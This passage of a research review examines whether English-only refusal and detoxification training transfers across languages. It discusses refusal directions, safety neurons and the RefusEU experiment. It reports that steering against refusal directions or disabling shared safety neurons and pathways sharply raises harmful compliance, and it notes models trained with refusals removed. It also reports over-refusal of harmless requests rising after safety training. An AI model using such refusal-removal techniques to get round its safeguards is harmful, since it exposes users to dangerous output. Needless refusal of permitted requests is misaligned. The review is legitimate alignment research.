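In mGPT, languages with higher retrieval accuracy tended to have larger percentage reductions in expected maximum toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.78 in Llama 2, 0.66 in the larger BLOOM model and 0.59 in the smaller one.

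A correlation of 0.73 means that retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages. With so few languages, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The languages are also not independent cases. Seven Romance and Germanic languages, which share an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, cluster together, with high retrieval accuracy and large reductions in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, where toxicity fell least, had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. The correlation therefore cannot separate the effect of similar representations from the effects of being related to English or having more pretraining text.

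### Pretraining share as a predictor

Neplenbroek and colleagues compared several possible predictors of how far toxicity fell in each language. Developers rarely publish the exact mixture of languages in their pretraining data, so the researchers used each language's share of a 2024 version of Common Crawl as a substitute. They calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the languages on two measures. A negative correlation below means toxicity fell further in languages that scored higher on the predictor.

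| Model | Sentence similarity to English | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.08 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Aya 23 8B | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.47 | 0.04 |

They conclude that pretraining share predicts transfer better than sentence similarity does. Pretraining share is the more consistent predictor, although similarity has the stronger correlation in base Gemma and Aya 23. Measures of how close a language is to English in family, geography and syntax did not correlate significantly with the results in any model.

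The researchers report that the correlations with pretraining share are statistically significant in every model except the two Aya models. But with one data point for each of 16 languages, a rank correlation must reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 1% level they use, and only one correlation in the table does. Unless they used several data points per language, these correlations are suggestive at best.

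The comparison is also not a fair test of retrieval accuracy, because Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged the similarity between each sentence and its English translation without checking whether the translation was more similar than other sentences were. If a model gave nearly all sentences similar vectors, whatever they meant, average similarity would be high in every language, but retrieval accuracy could still differ widely. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results show that average similarity is an unreliable predictor, but do not refute the finding about retrieval.

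The Aya results fit the language explanation better than they first appear to, because Aya's developers deliberately trained the models on all of the 16 languages except Swedish. A language's share of the web should therefore matter less to how well these models handle it. The Dutch results fit less well. Neplenbroek and colleagues found poor transfer to Dutch and attribute it to Dutch being a lower-resource language, but Dutch has a larger share of Common Crawl than Swedish, and transfer to Swedish was good.

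Web share also predicts refusal imperfectly. Deng and colleagues class Vietnamese as high-resource and Swahili as low-resource, but in their audit ChatGPT had the same unsafe rate, 7.9%, in both. Its rate in Thai, a medium-resource language, was 18.1%.

None of these studies measured whether retrieval accuracy or pretraining share predicts the effect of English-only refusal training. The case that pretraining governs both tasks therefore rests on correlations for detoxification and, for refusal, on ruling out other explanations. Retrieval accuracy would be a useful next test because measuring it requires translated sentences but no toxicity scorer. Researchers could measure it in Hausa or Igbo and use it to predict how well English refusal or detoxification training should work there.

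### Differences in models, data and methods

Experimental conditions could also have made refusal look worse than detoxification. But a condition can explain poor transfer only if it held back other languages more than English. Shen and colleagues' supervised English-only run halved the rate of harmful responses in English, so showing that their training was weak in general is not enough.

Shen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both trained base models, which suit detoxification better than refusal. A base model can already continue text, but if it ignores a request, researchers cannot tell whether it has learned to refuse. Using base models probably exaggerates the contrast between the two tasks, but it does not easily explain why refusal improved mainly in English. Before training, base Llama 2 gave relevant replies to 26% of English requests and to between 29% and 39% of those in Chinese,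 French, Portuguese and Spanish, so it was no worse at following requests in those languages.

Earlier safety training in several languages can make transfer look better than it is. In the studies behind the contrast, this affects only the detoxification results for some of the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained. It is not known whether finished products such as GPT-4 had such training.

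Li and colleagues used preference pairs made specifically to reduce toxicity. Shen and colleagues took their examples from HH-RLHF, a broader collection, although they say they trained only on examples about safety and ethics. Less focused data could teach the model incidental features of good English replies, such as their usual opening words, which would help little in Chinese. This would also exaggerate the contrast. But Jain and colleagues' toxicity results suggest that broad data does not always prevent transfer.

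The training method is an obvious possible explanation for the contrast, because Li and colleagues used DPO and Shen and colleagues did not. When Neplenbroek and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised training on the preferred responses from the same pairs, toxicity outside English rose instead of falling. Anyone who had tested only supervised training on these responses would have concluded that detoxification does not transfer to other languages.

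This is the best evidence that conditions could have produced the contrast, but Neplenbroek and colleagues report similar changes in English, so their supervised training apparently failed to detoxify the models at all. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, supervised training worked in English but had little effect in other languages. The effect of reinforcement learning is also unknown, because Li and colleagues did not test the algorithm that Shen and colleagues had used for it, leaving that to future work.

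The most quoted detoxification result comes from mGPT, a small model in which Li and colleagues trained every parameter. Comparing that result with audits of GPT-4 exaggerates the contrast. A highly capable model can also give a usable harmful answer in Zulu where a small one would produce nonsense, so the capable model may have a higher attack success rate even if both have learned to refuse equally well.

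Neither model size nor the use of adapters can explain the difference in Llama 2, because both groups used the version with 7 billion parameters and trained adapters rather than the full model. Adapters probably limited detoxification, which would make the contrast look smaller, but they seem to have made little difference to refusal. When Shen and colleagues repeated their ten-language supervised training without adapters, the harmful rate in low-resource languages was 70.0%, compared with 70.6% with adapters.

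### Why a difference between the tasks could remain

Even if pretraining strongly affects both tasks, one could still transfer better than the other. Suppose both kinds of English training work equally well in English. In Spanish, detoxification reduces toxicity by 80%, while refusal training reduces harmful responses by 40%. In Hindi, the reductions are 50% and 10%. The model's weaker Hindi would explain why both reductions are smaller than in Spanish, but not why refusal training is 40 points behind detoxification in both languages.

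If refusal transferred less well than toxicity reduction in the same model, after training by the same method, and in languages with equal retrieval accuracy, the gap would be evidence of a real difference between the tasks. If the gap disappeared under these matched conditions, there would be no need to suppose that refusal is inherently harder to transfer.

The Llama 2 results suggest that language does not fully explain the contrast. Li and colleagues found that detoxification worked especially well in that model in the Romance languages, which include three of the four shared languages in which refusal improved little. The contrast could still come from differences in the training method, examples or tests rather than from the task. Spanish is a better language than Hausa for testing this, because a failure in Hausa could simply mean that the model knows too little of the language.

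## Whether the refusal signal is shared across languages

If the task explains the contrast, a model's languages should share less of the internal structure behind refusal than they share of mGPT's toxic neurons. If the languages and experiments explain it, refusal should also rest on shared internal structure, at least in languages the model knows well. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found a good deal of sharing, but the evidence is much weaker for low-resource languages.

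### How researchers measure a refusal direction

Most of this work uses a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. At layer $\ell$ and a fixed token position, it is

$$
r_\ell=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}h_\ell(x)
$$

where $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $S$ is a set of harmless ones, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the model's state for request $x$. Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation:

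- In English, the average state is (1, 1) for harmless requests and (4, 5) for harmful ones. The refusal direction is (3, 4), which has a length of 5.
- In a second language, the averages are (6, 1) and (8, 2). The direction is (2, 1), which has a length of about 2.24.
- The cosine similarity of the two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths: (3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / (5 × 2.24), or about 0.89.

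A cosine of 1 means two directions are parallel, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The harmless averages are far apart because the languages differ, but the subtraction removes that offset. Here the two directions are nearly parallel, but the second is less than half as long, so a language can share the English direction and still have a much weaker signal.

The "refusal direction" is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so despite its name, the direction could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or both.

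### Directions that work in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated these directions in 14 languages. They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested ChatGPT on XSafety. They translated English requests with Google Translate and used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in each language. To test whether the directions affect behaviour, they tried to use them to strengthen or weaken the models' refusal of 572 other harmful requests per language.

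A refusal direction taken from English, German, Chinese or Thai changed behaviour in all the other languages. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Using the German, Chinese or Thai direction to weaken refusal brought compliance near or above 90% in nearly every language. The directions were also roughly parallel across languages.

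The study's design makes close agreement between languages more likely. It used translations of the same English prompts for every language, and the harmful prompts came from different collections than the harmless ones. Any difference in subject or style between the collections would appear in every language and make the directions look more alike. Such differences cannot easily explain the changes in behaviour, which are the stronger evidence of a shared signal.

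Wang and colleagues also calculated directions only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse. Their results therefore show that the inclination to refuse works in much the same way in many languages, but not that it is equally common in them.

Harmful and harmless requests were less distinct from each other outside English. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2, where the score was 0.31 in English and between 0.23 and 0.29 in the other four languages reported.

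Wang and colleagues conclude that models refuse less outside English because they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly. The silhouette scores they use to measure this separation support the conclusion only in part. Llama had its lowest score in German, yet it complied with only 3.5% of harmful German requests. In Yoruba, its score was higher, at 0.32, but it complied with 83%. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests formed a compact group that was still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal.

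### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, and it was also the main exception. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, therefore repeated the procedure in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests before any intervention:

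| Language | Compliance | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Separation follows compliance much more closely in Qwen than in Llama. Strengthening the English signal lowered Qwen's compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Adding the English signal can therefore make Qwen refuse even in languages where it hardly ever does, but that does not mean it can tell which requests to refuse.

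Directions calculated from the new languages were less effective than the English one. The Belarusian direction weakened refusal almost as well as the English one in most languages. The Bashkir direction barely affected English, where compliance rose from 5% to 6%. Ivanova concludes that how well a direction transfers depends on how reliably the model refuses in the source language, and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language.

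The second half of this conclusion is too strong. The Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. These effects are large, though smaller than those of the English direction. In Bashkir and Tajik themselves, compliance was already so high that weakening refusal could not raise it much further.

The results support a gradual decline in a direction's usefulness as the model complies with more harmful requests. The Thai direction worked in the earlier study although Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21% of harmful Thai requests, and the Belarusian direction worked at 25% compliance. At around 90% compliance, a direction is much less useful. One likely reason is that a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to measure, so the difference between the averages mostly reflects other features of the prompts.

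Ivanova also found that the relevant layer can change with the language. She calculated the English direction at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The two were much more similar at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 20 to 25. A low similarity at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a shared signal. The translations are also uncertain because no native speaker of the three languages checked them.

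### The retained component in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a much more negative conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, extends an English collection of questions that models should not answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then rewrote them with local phrasing and cultural references.

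To measure how much of the English signal survives in another language $X$, the researchers calculate a retained component:

$$
R_X=100\times\frac{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_X}{r_{\mathrm{en}}\cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}}
$$

This equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the length of $r_X$ relative to $r_{\mathrm{en}}$, as a percentage. In the example above, the dot product is 10 and the squared length of the English direction is 25, so the second language retains 40%. A negative value means that harmful requests move the state away from the English direction. At layer 16, the corrected translations gave these values:

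| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |

Only the value for Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%, and half the values are negative. Cultural rewriting made little difference to most of them. For example, the Swahili value in Llama became 27.7%.

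Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models have no universal, language-independent representation of harm in these languages. But their choice of harmless prompts makes low similarity to English hard to interpret. The harmless English texts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences, and those in the other three languages from general instruction data. Each direction therefore mixes the difference between harmful and harmless requests with a difference between text collections. Because that second difference varies by language, it could lower the similarity to English even if the model represented harm in the same way.

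The harmless prompts also affect another of the paper's findings. The literal and localised directions have cosine similarities of 0.95 or more, which the researchers interpret as semantic agreement between the two versions. But they calculated both directions by subtracting the same harmless average. If that average is far from both groups of harmful prompts, the two directions will be similar almost regardless of whether the versions agree in meaning.

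German would have been a useful control. Llama 3.1 8B refuses nearly all harmful requests in German, and Wang and colleagues found that German and English share a refusal direction in that model. If the LoDNA procedure also gave German a retained component near zero, the procedure would be at fault. The researchers who used LoDNA write that no suitable control exists among models of this size, but they mean a moderately resourced language with good safety alignment, and a high-resource language could still have tested the procedure.

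They also caution that larger models may behave differently from those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main results come from one layer, although Ivanova found that the best layer can vary between languages. All the results come from the final input token.

The link between this geometry and behaviour is also weak. Oppong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would begin its reply with one of several standard refusal phrases. For the literal prompts, the average was only 1.05%. They infer that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases, but their measure misses refusals that are worded differently, and they give no English figure for comparison. Hausa had the highest probability, 3.6%, despite having some of the lowest retained components, while Swahili had only 0.2%. However, native speakers who read the replies found that Llama refused comparatively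 well in Swahili, which fits its retained component.

Some questions in the set don't naturally call for refusal, such as those that ask for medical or legal advice, or that invite the model to endorse a stereotype, which it could correct without declining. The models also often repeated themselves or replied in the wrong language. The study therefore shows that the models handle potentially harmful questions poorly in these languages, but it gives only weak evidence about whether English refusal training can transfer to them.

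### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model that complies with a malicious request might have failed to detect the malice, or it might have detected it and complied anyway. The measurements described so far do not distinguish these failures well.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A chat model receives a user's request followed by a few formatting tokens that mark where its reply should begin. The researchers compared internal states at the end of the request with those at the end of the formatting tokens in two Llama models and Qwen2. They paid particular attention to cases where the models had answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

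At the end of the request, the states grouped mainly by harm. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones, so the states encoded the harm even when the model did not refuse. At the end of the formatting tokens, the same requests were closer to others that the model answered than to those it refused.

In a further test, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the direction found at the first position made the model answer yes, but when they strengthened the one found at the second position, it still began its answer with "No". This is good evidence that the first direction represents harm and the second is tied more closely to refusing. However, the study was not about differences between languages.

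It also shows why LoDNA's use of a single token position is a limitation. If formatting tokens followed the request, the final token would mostly reflect the decision to refuse, and the score there could be low even if the model had recognized the harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their analysis, which they say examines a stage after the model identifies harm.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) looks for the two failures in Sarvam-30B, a model made for English and major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it replies. It uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. This pairing avoids much of the problem with mismatched text collections in LoDNA.

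They calculated a harm direction from the requests and a separate refusal direction from cases where the model refused or complied. The harm direction is calculated in much the same way as what the LoDNA study calls a refusal direction. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions in English and the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90. The Indian-language directions were also strong, at 59% to 67% of the length of the English one. These figures imply a retained component of roughly 53% to 60%, far above any value in LoDNA.

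The harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in every language, so the model does not directly turn a strong harm signal into an equally strong refusal, but the signal still influenced its decision. When the researchers kept strengthening the harm signal as the model wrote, it refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same strength made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

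These results suggest that Sarvam often detects malice in a request but does not refuse. If the user who wants to cheat his neighbour writes in Tamil, the model's middle layers can represent his request as harmful, much as they would in English, but the model may still write the plan.

Kompella and Mahajan think the later layers may be responsible. In Sarvam, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language. By the last layer it shared at most two, about what chance would produce.

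The in-depth evidence covers only one model, Sarvam, and comes from a small company whose results other researchers have yet to confirm. Sarvam also reasoned mainly in English script when replying in Indian languages, which may help its languages share a harm signal. Languages might share less of this signal in a model that answers directly.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a similar pattern in three models that reply directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In eight languages, they picked the five features at each layer that best predicted harmful replies, the five that best predicted harmless ones, and the five that best identified the language.

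Languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but safety features were most informative in later ones. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, safety features pointed in directions similar to those of language features. In Gemma 2 the two stayed largely separate, so how independently of language safety can be handled seems to vary by model. Changing safety features sometimes also changed the language of the reply. Neplenbroek and colleagues likewise found that detoxification made Llama 3.1 Instruct less consistent in its language, so this problem is not unique to refusal.

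If a model fails to detect that a Hausa request is malicious, English training that makes it more likely to refuse requests it detects as harmful will help little. If it detects the malice but complies anyway, that training might also work in Hausa, depending on how much of the link between detecting harm and refusing the two languages share.

### Neurons and pathways shared with English

Two related studies have looked for the individual components that models use to refuse. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention parts of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. They searched separately in several languages and called a neuron shared if it also appeared in the English set. Shared neurons make up less than 0.3% of the total.

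Models tended to be safer in languages that shared more of these safety neurons with English. Disabling a language's safety neurons raised the average attack success rate by 26 to 37 points, depending on the model and test. Disabling only the neurons shared with English raised the rate in other languages by 6 to 12 points, while disabling the same number of random neurons changed it by less than 2 points. Losing the shared neurons therefore did much less damage than losing the full set, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. Their results suggest that shared attention neurons contribute to refusal but don't account for most of it.

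In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in feed-forward neurons. They looked for pathways, pairs of safety neurons in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together or influence each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, disrupting all of a language's safety pathways raised the average attack success rate in non-English languages from 31% to 60% on translated AdvBench requests. Disrupting only the pathways shared with English raised it to 53%. Disrupting random pathways again made little difference.

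In Qwen3-8B, disrupting the shared pathways raised the rate to 92%, but disrupting the full set, which includes them, raised it only to 83%. This surprising result suggests that the size of the effect doesn't reliably measure how much the pathways normally contribute to refusal. The comparison with random pathways is still convincing evidence that each model uses some of the same components to refuse in different languages.

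Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B on safe responses, updating only parameters linked to these pathways. In one experiment, they left each of five languages out of the training in turn and tested the model on it. On average, the attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 3.7% to 0.7% on AdvBench and from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. In Bengali, it fell from 13.0% to 7.3% on MultiJail. Refusal training can therefore carry over to a language it did not include. But the model was trained on safety examples in several other languages and already refused most requests, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of English.

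### Comparison with the toxic neurons

Li and colleagues showed that changing neurons found with English data reduced toxicity across 17 languages. The directions found by Wang and colleagues pass a similar test for refusal in 11 of the 16 non-English languages where researchers have shown that detoxification transfers. For those 11 languages, it is hard to argue that detoxification transfers better simply because models use shared structure to produce toxic text but separate structure in each language to refuse.

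The two signals may still differ in how reliably prompts activate them. Toxic prompts in many languages activated mGPT's toxic neurons before any detoxification. Harmful requests outside English seem to activate the refusal signal less reliably, even when the model could use that signal to refuse. Detoxification may therefore have an advantage, because its shared neurons are already active. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies measured both signals in the same model. There is also no toxic-neuron evidence for languages such as Hausa or Tajik.

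The studies of shared safety components started from English, as did the search for toxic neurons, so they can miss structure that only Korean and Japanese share. The models also differ, since mGPT is a small base model and the refusal studies used post-trained models with 7 to 30 billion parameters.

Those finished models had already learned to refuse, and some, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, probably learned from examples in several languages. Training a model on refusals in English, German and Thai may create a shared refusal direction that English examples alone would not. Finding such a direction afterwards shows that the languages can share a refusal signal, but not how much of that signal English-only training would create.

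## Refusal training in English alone under controlled conditions

To measure how well English refusal training carries over to other languages, researchers have to train a model on English refusals alone and test it in those languages before and after, as Li and colleagues did for detoxification. Shen and colleagues tried this with base Llama 2, using methods other than DPO, and found little transfer. Krasnodębska and colleagues later used DPO, and training on English preference pairs removed roughly three quarters or more of the harmful responses in every other language they tested. They still conclude that English training is not enough.

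### The RefusEU experiment

Their dataset, RefusEU, covers six languages they class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). They had language models write harmful requests separately in each language, rather than translating one English set. The requests cover 14 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as slang and role play. A researcher read machine translations of 100 pairs of preferred and rejected responses per language and found that every preferred response was a safe refusal. The rejected responses varied more, with 93% of the English ones actually dangerous but only 57% of the German ones.

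Krasnodębska and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 70B Instruct that others had modified to remove refusals. They trained each on several mixtures of the data. The English-only set had 2,889 pairs, and the "balanced" set had 2,889 pairs in each of the 12 languages, or 34,668 in all. They also trained the 8B model on each language separately. They tested the models on 1,400 new requests per language. Two automatic classifiers judged whether each response was harmful, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

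The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Own language" means that the model trained only on the language in that row.

| Tested language | 8B, before | 8B, English only | 8B, own language | 70B, before | 70B, English only | 70B, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81.1 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| German | 26.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 49.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Italian | 64.3 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 66.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
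| French | 49.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 73.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 76.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Portuguese | 70.2 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 74.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Polish | 79.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 58.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Slovak | 62.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 73.3 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 50.4 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
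| Latvian | 53.9 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 57.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

Leaving English out of the averages changes little. Over the other 11 languages, English-only training lowered the rate from 58.0% to 2.7% in the 8B model and from 66.7% to 5.6% in the 70B model.

### What the figures say about the conclusion

Krasnodębska and colleagues write in their abstract that aligning models only in English is "insufficient to ensure cross-lingual safety". The results for the 70B model support this. After English-only training, it almost never gave a harmful response in English, but it still did so for about one in five requests in Slovenian and one in seven in Slovak, so testing it only in English would miss a serious weakness.

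The paper's final section makes the stronger claim that safety alignment does not reliably transfer from English. This is harder to reconcile with the table, because even in Slovenian, the worst case, English pairs removed 73% of the harmful responses. A model's final level of safety is a separate measure from how much of the improvement came from English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes the RefusEU result as uneven transfer, which fits the figures better.

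For the 8B model, balanced training gave an average attack success rate of 3.5%, the highest of the four main mixtures. English alone gave 2.5%, and training on every language except English gave the lowest rate, 2.1%. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced set gave the lowest rates for both models, but these figures, from their own table, contradict that for the 8B model. The paper gives a single figure for each mixture and language, so differences of about a percentage point may be due to chance.

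The 70B model clearly did better with the balanced set, but that set also contained 12 times as many examples, so the comparison cannot show whether the model needed other languages or just more training. Training it on 34,668 English pairs would have distinguished between these explanations.

After training on 17,334 pairs in the six high-resource languages, six times as many as in the English set, the 70B model still had an attack success rate of 11.1% in Slovenian. Doubling the data by adding pairs in Slovenian and the other five low-resource languages lowered the rate to 1.5%. Examples in Slovenian or closely related languages probably contributed something that more data in high-resource languages would not have.

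### Training on one language at a time

The single-language runs avoid this problem because every run used the same number of pairs. English was the best training language overall. It worked better than training in the tested language for seven of the 11 other languages, including Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian. In Portuguese, the attack success rate was 0.4% after training on English pairs and 4.9% after training on Portuguese pairs.

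After training on French, the average rate in the other 11 languages was 3.7%, close to the 2.7% after training on English. Training on German gave 6.2%, the Slavic languages, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese gave between 8% and 13%, Lithuanian gave 16.0%, and Latvian gave 22.0%. Transfer was also far from symmetrical. English training lowered the rate in Latvian from 54% to 6%, but Latvian training lowered the rate in English only from 75% to 35%.

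Krasnodębska and colleagues say that transfer is more effective between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Polish and Czech. In this experiment, though, training in English mattered more than training in a related language. Training in Spanish or Portuguese did help in the other language, but training on English pairs left a lower rate in Portuguese than training on Spanish pairs did, and a lower rate in Czech than training on Polish pairs did. French training had its worst result in Italian, where it left a rate of 13%, and training in either Baltic language helped little in the other.

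The quality of the rejected responses does not explain the order of the training languages well. Only 63% of the Latvian ones were dangerous, but the share was even lower in German, which was one of the better training languages.

### Replies in the wrong language

After English-only training, the share of non-English requests that the 8B model answered in the language of the request fell from about 90% to 65%. It was only 45% in German, 41% in Czech and 23% in Slovak. The 70B model still answered almost entirely in the right language, whatever it was trained on.

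Training on English examples was not the only cause of answers in the wrong language. After training on German pairs alone, the 8B model answered German requests in German only 17% of the time, even though the preferred response in every pair was a German refusal. DPO may have made German text in general less likely, along with harmful German answers. The 8B starting model may also have been fragile. The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct almost always answered in the user's language, but the version without refusals, which was the starting point for this training, already failed to do so for a quarter of the Slovak requests.

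A refusal in English still counts as safe, so language switching may have made the transfer look better than it was. The single-language runs somewhat support this. The next table averages the results for Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian in models trained on a language outside that group.

| Training language | Attack success rate in the four Slavic languages | Replies in the right language |
|---|---|---|
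| None (starting model) | 64.5% | 84% |
| French | 1.8% | 12% |
| English | 2.5% | 46% |
| German | 3.7% | 8% |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 37% |
| Italian | 13.1% | 84% |
| Portuguese | 13.5% | 76% |
| Lithuanian | 16.0% | 7% |
| Latvian | 24.7% | 20% |

Models trained on French or German seldom gave harmful responses in the Slavic languages, but they also seldom replied in those languages. The models trained on Italian and Portuguese replied in the right language and gave harmful responses more often. The Lithuanian model was an exception to this pattern, since it rarely used the right language and was still among the least safe.

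Language switching cannot account for most of the improvement. After English-only training, 3.6% of responses to Slovak prompts were harmful, and 23.4% were in Slovak. If every harmful response was in Slovak, 15.5% of the Slovak responses were harmful, compared with 62% before training. That is the highest such figure for any language. Switching may help explain why the 8B model looks safer than the 70B model in Slovak and Slovenian, where the larger model kept answering in the user's language.

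A model may also have a low attack success rate because it has become worse at answering requests of any kind. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model's correctness score fell from about 2.1 to 1.1 after English-only training, almost the lowest possible. These scores should be treated with some caution because several fluency and correctness columns in the paper's tables are identical, which suggests a copying error. The model's score on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not fall.

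The experiment did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues, who trained several models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, found that such refusals can increase sharply. Supervised training lowered the attack success rate of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from 21.5% to 4.3% across 60 languages, but it also raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 2.7% to 28.4%. DPO reduced this share only to 19.8%. In English, the share stayed at about 10%. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the true increase is probably smaller.

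### The same models on toxicity prompts

Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their 8B models on two multilingual toxicity tests: RTP-LX, which Li and colleagues used, and PolygloToxicityPrompts. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to measuring both tasks on one model. They report the share of responses that count as harmful, which is not comparable with toxicity probability.

| Test | Languages | Before | English only | Balanced | Reduction with English only |
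|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests (RefusEU) | 12 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 96% |
| RTP-LX | 12 | 18.1% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 95% |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 8 | 19.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 84% |

Training on English refusal pairs worked well on all three tests. On RTP-LX, English-only training outperformed the other main mixtures, and the average fell to 0.4% in the low-resource languages. The first row is no worse than the other two, which suggests that refusing malicious requests is not much harder to transfer than avoiding toxic text.

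But the three rows may partly measure the same behaviour. A model that has learned to refuse can also decline to continue an abusive passage, which would lower its rate on the toxicity tests without changing the words it uses when it does continue. The models also received only refusal training. Completing the comparison would require training the same starting model on English detoxification pairs and testing it on the same prompts.

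### Comparison with detoxification in Llama 3

The most natural comparison from the detoxification studies is Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues lowered its toxicity probability from 64.2% to 20.1%, a 69% reduction. English-only refusal training in the RefusEU 8B model achieved a 96% reduction. By these figures, refusal transferred better than detoxification, the opposite of what earlier studies reported.

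The percentages are not like for like, though, and most of the differences between the studies favour refusal:

- Toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations. If the continuations were independent, the chance that any one was toxic fell from about 4.0% to 0.9%, a reduction of 78%.
- Li and colleagues trained on encyclopedia text and tested on prompts from ordinary and often hostile writing. In RefusEU, the training and test requests came from the same process and covered the same harms and styles.
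- Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of Llama 3's parameters, which probably limited the effect.
- Their 17 languages included Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, while RefusEU has only European languages, all written in the Latin alphabet.
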